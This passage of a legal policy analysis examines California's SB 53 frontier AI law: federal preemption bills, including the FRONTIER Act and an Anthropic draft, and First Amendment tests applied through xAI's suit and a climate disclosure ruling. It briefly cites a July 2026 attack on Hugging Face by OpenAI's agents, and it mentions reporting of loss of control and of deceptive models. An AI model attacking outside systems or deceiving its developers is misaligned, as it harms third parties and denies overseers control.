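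A company can comply with the strictest of the existing California, New York, and Illinois laws on frontier models without violating the other two. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar to California's, apart from Illinois's audit requirement.

### Who could sue?

An AI company could sue if SB 53 forced it to spend money on compliance or exposed it to a penalty. A large frontier developer could easily show this, but a smaller one would have a harder time because SB 53 sets no fines for smaller developers. Trade groups can also sue on behalf of their members, as the technology group NetChoice did over California's online marketplace law. Federal civil rights law expressly allows companies to bring Commerce Clause claims against state officials.

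The federal government can sue a state whose law interferes with federal law without waiting for a company to sue first. It sued Arizona over the state's immigration law, for example, and largely won in 2012. To challenge SB 53 on this ground, it would have to identify a federal law that SB 53 obstructs. A Commerce Clause suit wouldn't require one, but businesses normally bring such claims to protect their own trade, and a judge might ask what entitles the Justice Department to bring one for them.

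If a developer sued over SB 53, the Justice Department could not join the case the way it did in Colorado, because that route required a discrimination claim. It could ask to join under the ordinary rules of federal procedure, which let a judge admit an agency when a party's claim or defense is based on a statute or executive order the agency administers. A Commerce Clause claim is based on the Constitution, so the judge could refuse. The department could still file a statement of interest, as it did in Minnesota.

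### An act of Congress

In a commentary, Jung argues that the administration has shifted its attention from litigation to Congress, the only branch that can broadly preempt state laws. Congress could override SB 53 with one sentence in a federal statute, and courts would have little to decide beyond the scope of that sentence.

#### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. *Great American AI Act Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, says the draft would "federalize" SB 53 and preempt AB 2013 and the watermarking part of SB 942. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft does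 not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

In exchange, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire federally licensed auditors. State attorneys general could help enforce these duties. The transparency and audit requirements would also expire after three years, according to DLA Piper.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the minimum standards set by state laws into a federal maximum. The draft would bar states from regulating how a model is developed but let them regulate how it is deployed. The group's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that this distinction fails because developers do the core safety work, including fixing a biased or dangerous model. A state might therefore be able to punish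 a harmful use but not to require the fix that would prevent it. NetChoice, by contrast, objected to the audit rules as "aggressive".

#### The FRONTIER Act

The same two lawmakers introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). These areas cover most of SB 53.

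California might argue that obligations already in force are not "new". But the clause bans enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that it covers existing obligations too. The sponsors also say the clause is "aimed at" SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

SB 53's whistleblower rules would probably survive, because they fall outside the three areas. AB 2013 would probably survive too, because the training data summaries it requires have little to do with catastrophic risk. The bill also exempts child safety laws and general laws that do not target AI developers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on general laws, so it could probably continue.

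The FRONTIER Act is stricter in some respects than SB 53, the law it would replace. Developers would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, which SB 53 does not require. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. California's attorney general could enforce the reporting and audit rules but would have to step aside if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations. The preemption clause has no expiry date.

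#### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that would preempt SB 53. Anthropic had been circulating it to a few congressional offices. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, according to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. The lower threshold could cover many of the Claude models that SB 53 may miss.

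Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. States and their courts could not suspend a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said this would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting a dangerous model. Hashim also objected that the department could never set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could strengthen the rules after the state laws were gone.

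| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on SB 53 | Overrides it for three years | Overrides most of it, with no end date | Overrides it |
| Outside evaluators | Need a federal license | Need a federal license | Can certify themselves |
| Stopping a dangerous model | No emergency order | Commerce Secretary can order it | Commerce Department must go to court |

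Anthropic's federal affairs chief, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. He conceded that its preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The company would also reconsider the risk thresholds, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that Cimino was offering marginal changes and had missed the central problem. The leak was awkward for Anthropic because, as Jung reported in June, the company had wanted courts to interpret preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in favor of the states.

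#### After the midterms

None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. The June text was a discussion draft, and no member of Congress is known to have introduced Anthropic's. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) appears to count it among the bills that had advanced, but reported on September 17 that none had reached the House floor. Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

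*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities in the next Congress at at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. Congress is therefore very unlikely to simply ban state AI laws, but it could still agree to replace state rules with federal ones. Three of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors are Democrats. Other Democrats, such as Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, oppose any preemption of the states, and so do some Republicans. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

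Democrats also can't legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump wants a single national standard, so he could refuse to sign a bill that doesn't include preemption. Most Democrats would probably want strict requirements on companies in return for giving up SB 53, but in June the White House was skeptical of such requirements (Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026)).

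## Does the First Amendment allow California to compel AI safety disclosures?

California can probably require AI developers to report safety incidents and publish basic facts about their models. Its power to make them publish assessments of catastrophic risk is much less clear. No court has ruled on SB 53 under the First Amendment, which restricts compelled speech as well as censorship. But since 2024 the Ninth Circuit has blocked several California reporting requirements on free speech grounds, and it is now considering xAI's challenge to AB 2013, the training data law.

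### Three tests for compelled speech

In such a case, a judge first decides how strong a justification the state must give for its law. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests.

The most lenient standard for compelled disclosures, which most disclosure laws pass, comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Supreme Court let the state require him to add that they might still owe costs. Under this standard, a state may compel a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and isn't unduly burdensome.

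*Central Hudson* (1980) sets an intermediate test for commercial speech. The state must show that its interest is substantial, that the law directly advances it, and that the law goes no further than necessary. By default, courts apply strict scrutiny to other laws that dictate what someone must say. Such a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest, and few laws meet that standard.

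The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the speech is commercial and whether it is controversial. Commercial speech usually means speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement, but courts disagree about how much else it includes. Controversy became a bigger obstacle for states in 2018, when the Supreme Court ruled for crisis pregnancy centers that California had ordered to post notices about state services, including abortion. The Ninth Circuit has since rejected cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, finding them controversial because scientists disagreed about the danger. AI developers could point out that experts also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI.

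### The challenge to AB 2013

xAI sued California on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it posted a short summary of its training data that it said gave away no trade secrets. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argued that fuller compliance would hand competitors "a roadmap" to its models while doing little for consumers, who care more about how a model performs. The company made three constitutional claims: that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation, and was too vague.

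Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court in Los Angeles and Riverside denied xAI a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026, but accepted that the company had the right to sue. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he saw a credible threat of enforcement because xAI did not want to disclose more and the state would not rule out acting against it.

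#### Bernal's reasoning

Bernal began with strict scrutiny because AB 2013 makes companies speak directly to the public. He then found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people choose between AI models. xAI argued that California's real aim was to root out "biased" data and so influence what models say. Bernal answered that the passage xAI relied on came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute itself was meant to control models' outputs, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

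Bernal was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He thought it implausible that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. However, he said xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning later. Evidence might show that the summaries do little to help consumers, or that the state could have achieved its aim by asking for less.

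The trade secrets claim failed for lack of detail. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had mostly described the AI industry in general. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned its data in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

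xAI's vagueness claim focused on undefined terms such as "dataset" and "high-level summary". Bernal replied that the law lists 12 topics a summary must cover, and that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. He left some questions open, such as whether "training" data differs from data used in "development".

Bernal ruled only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. He later paused the case while xAI appealed, and AB 2013 remains in force.

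#### The appeal

xAI wants the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny. It defines commercial speech narrowly, as speech that does no more than propose a transaction, and says it has no economic motive to publish the summaries. It also tries to distinguish *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that made drug companies report on their prices. Those companies reported to a state agency, xAI argues, whereas AB 2013 requires it to address the public. In its reply brief, filed in September, xAI added that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals what data to collect, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

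California describes the summaries as factual information about a product. The state argues that they help people compare AI systems and work out where a system's biases or limitations might come from. It also argues that xAI still has not named a trade secret it would have to reveal. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state also claimed "an important governmental interest" in transparency.

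The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed a brief supporting California with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups. They compare the summaries to ingredient labels and note that xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients at the February hearing. Their best legal point is a 2019 decision in which the Ninth Circuit upheld a Berkeley notice about cell phone radiation under *Zauderer* and held that the test is not limited to preventing deception. If the appeals judges follow that decision, AB 2013 could face an easier test than the one Bernal applied. The Knight Institute also asked for a relaxed standard.

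The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is difficult for the state because AB 2013's list of topics is explicitly not exhaustive. Popular AI noted that the court had published no decision by November 28, and none was known in early December. The ruling will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief.

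### Where California has lost

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content. A lower court had approved the law under *Zauderer*, but the appeals court found that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. The judges suggested that California could require companies to publish their existing moderation policies, but it could not make them explain their approach to categories the state had chosen, including hate speech, racism and misinformation.

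The Ninth Circuit had taken a similar view of risk reports a few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024). California had required online businesses to assess how their products might expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce the danger. The court objected that businesses had to "opine on and mitigate the risk", and applied strict scrutiny. The reports were confidential and went to the Attorney General only on request, so confidentiality alone does not protect a reporting law.

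California also lost the case over AB 2839, which banned certain deceptive election deepfakes and required labels on parodies. Judge John Mendez blocked most of it in October 2024, partly because a label of the required size could fill the whole screen, and struck the law down in August 2025. The decision has little bearing on SB 53 because AB 2839 restricted political speech by ordinary people, while SB 53 requires companies to publish documents about their own products and work.

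#### The climate ruling

The most important precedent for SB 53 may be a Ninth Circuit ruling on two California climate disclosure laws. A divided panel issued it on November 9, 2026, nine days before the xAI argument. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, called the result a partial victory for the US Chamber of Commerce and the other business groups that had sued.

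One of the laws, SB 253, makes companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. From 2027 they would also have had to report emissions by others, such as their suppliers. The judges treated the first group of figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations and matter to investors. The requirement to report them passed intermediate scrutiny, partly because studies found that emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under mandatory reporting, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The judges held that the second group was not commercial speech and that the requirement to report it probably failed strict scrutiny.

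The other law, SB 261, required companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish reports on how climate change threatens their finances. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict legislation, lawsuits and harm to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The court saw these as value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject and held that the whole law was probably unconstitutional. The judges said California could have encouraged voluntary reports or regulated emissions directly.

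The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, and WilmerHale thought further review was likely, but it binds other Ninth Circuit panels while it stands. It should help California defend AB 2013, because what data a company used for training is a fact about its own product. Its effect on SB 53 is more mixed.

### Applying the tests to SB 53

#### The published safety framework

The requirement that large developers publish a framework on catastrophic risk is the most vulnerable to challenge. A challenger would compare it to SB 261. To write a framework, a company has to decide which capabilities could contribute to a catastrophe that has never happened, how likely that is, and what safeguards would be enough. People in the AI industry disagree sharply about these questions, and the state has chosen the subject and defined its central term. A company that considers catastrophic risk a distraction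 must still explain how it manages that risk. The challenger could also rely on *NetChoice*, where the reports likewise dealt with assessing and reducing risk.

The framework may also be hard to classify as commercial speech. AB 2013 informs people choosing a product, but SB 53 mainly protects the public, including people who never use AI. The link to a sale is weakest where the framework covers models that a company uses only internally.

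California's best answer is that a framework describes what a company does. Developers write the text themselves and can add that they think the risk is small. SB 53 does not tell them what level of danger is acceptable or require them to agree that disaster is likely. That makes the framework closer to the existing moderation policies that the judges in *X Corp.* thought a state could ask for than to a cancer warning drafted by officials. The state could also argue that business customers and investors want to know whether a developer can control its models. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would make it harder to dismiss loss of control as pure speculation.

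However, the argument about existing policies does not fully fit SB 53, which requires large developers to create a framework if they don't have one and prescribes its topics. Several leading companies voluntarily published similar documents before the law, but a newcomer might have to form and express views it otherwise would not.

A judge could divide the framework as the climate panel divided SB 253. The requirements to describe how a company protects its model weights or uses outside assessors would probably survive, because those descriptions are mostly factual. Setting thresholds for catastrophic risk and judging whether safeguards are adequate involve more opinion, so those requirements could easily face strict scrutiny.

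If courts applied strict scrutiny, California could easily show that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. It would have more trouble showing that SB 53 is narrowly tailored. A challenger could argue that the state should collect frameworks in confidence or set safety standards itself. Legislators chose disclosure partly because it burdens companies less than direct regulation, yet a law that required specific safeguards might raise fewer free speech problems. California would also struggle to produce evidence that SB 53 works comparable to the emissions studies, since the law has been in force for less than a year.

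#### Transparency reports

Smaller developers must publish mostly ordinary product information with a new model, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. These facts are at least as uncontroversial as the training data summaries that AB 2013 requires, and the requirement should survive even if xAI wins its appeal on broader grounds than expected.

Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Whether a model completed a simulated cyberattack is a fact, but the conclusion that it therefore poses an acceptable risk is a judgment. California could reduce its legal exposure by accepting reports that cover only the tests and their results, although the public would then learn less about how the company interpreted them.

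#### Confidential reports to the state

The incident reporting requirement is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than the framework requirement. Incident reports mostly describe events that have already happened, such as a death or the theft of model weights, and they go to the Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. Governments have long required companies to report accidents in this way. *Stolfi* gives California a precedent for requiring reports to an agency, although drug companies' request for the Supreme Court to intervene in that case was still pending in July 2026, according to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology.

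The rule on deceptive models is a partial exception, because a developer must use some judgment to decide whether its model's deception "materially increased" catastrophic risk. But the judgment is about a specific event, and a court that objected to the wording could still leave the other reporting rules in place.

The summaries of risk from internal use are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. They too are confidential, but they contain assessments of what might go wrong, as the reports in *NetChoice* did. They also cover models that the company may never sell, so California would have trouble calling the summaries commercial speech. Its best defense is that SB 53 requires a summary of the company's own assessments and does not dictate the conclusions.

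#### Following the framework

The rule that large developers must follow their own frameworks mainly regulates conduct. If a company promises to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release and then skips the tests, California would fine it for skipping them, not for anything it said. The First Amendment rarely prevents a state from holding a business to its commitments.

A company could object that the state forced it to make the promise. That objection would matter most if a court had struck down the duty to write a framework, because there might be nothing left to enforce. If the court blocked only the publication requirement, California could argue that developers must still write a framework and follow it in private. The Attorney General could demand a copy during an investigation, but outsiders could no longer compare the company's promises with its behavior.

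*NetChoice* is less of a threat here than it is to the risk reports. The safeguards in that case concerned what children could read and watch online, so requiring them affected other people's speech. SB 53 deals with weapons, crimes and loss of control. A developer might still argue that restricting a model's answers restricts speech, but the law lets the company choose its safeguards.

#### False statements and whistleblowers

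The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so California can almost certainly punish a developer that lies to customers about its safety tests. SB 53's ban on false statements would be harder to defend if the state used it against an executive's remarks in a political debate about AI risk. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court held that false statements do not lose all protection merely because they are false. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith makes the ban easier to defend.

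The whistleblower rules should be safe. They forbid companies to punish employees for reporting danger, which is a limit on how employers behave.

#### Trade secrets and vagueness

xAI's other two arguments would be weaker against SB 53 than against AB 2013. Because developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish under SB 53, a company would struggle to show that the state had taken them.

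A vagueness claim would be somewhat stronger, because phrases such as "materially contribute" are open to interpretation and fines can reach $1 million. But the definition of catastrophic risk sets numerical thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage, and a developer accused of breaching its framework would have written that framework itself.

#### What could survive

Under SB 53, if a court strikes down one provision, the others stay in force, so losing the framework requirement would not automatically end the rest. In the case over California's climate law, SB 253, the trial court must now decide whether the valid reporting rules can stand without the part that probably failed. SB 53's incident reports, basic model facts, whistleblower rules and most of its ban on false statements could work without a published framework. The state would still learn about some serious incidents, but the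 public would lose its main source of information on how companies plan to prevent them.
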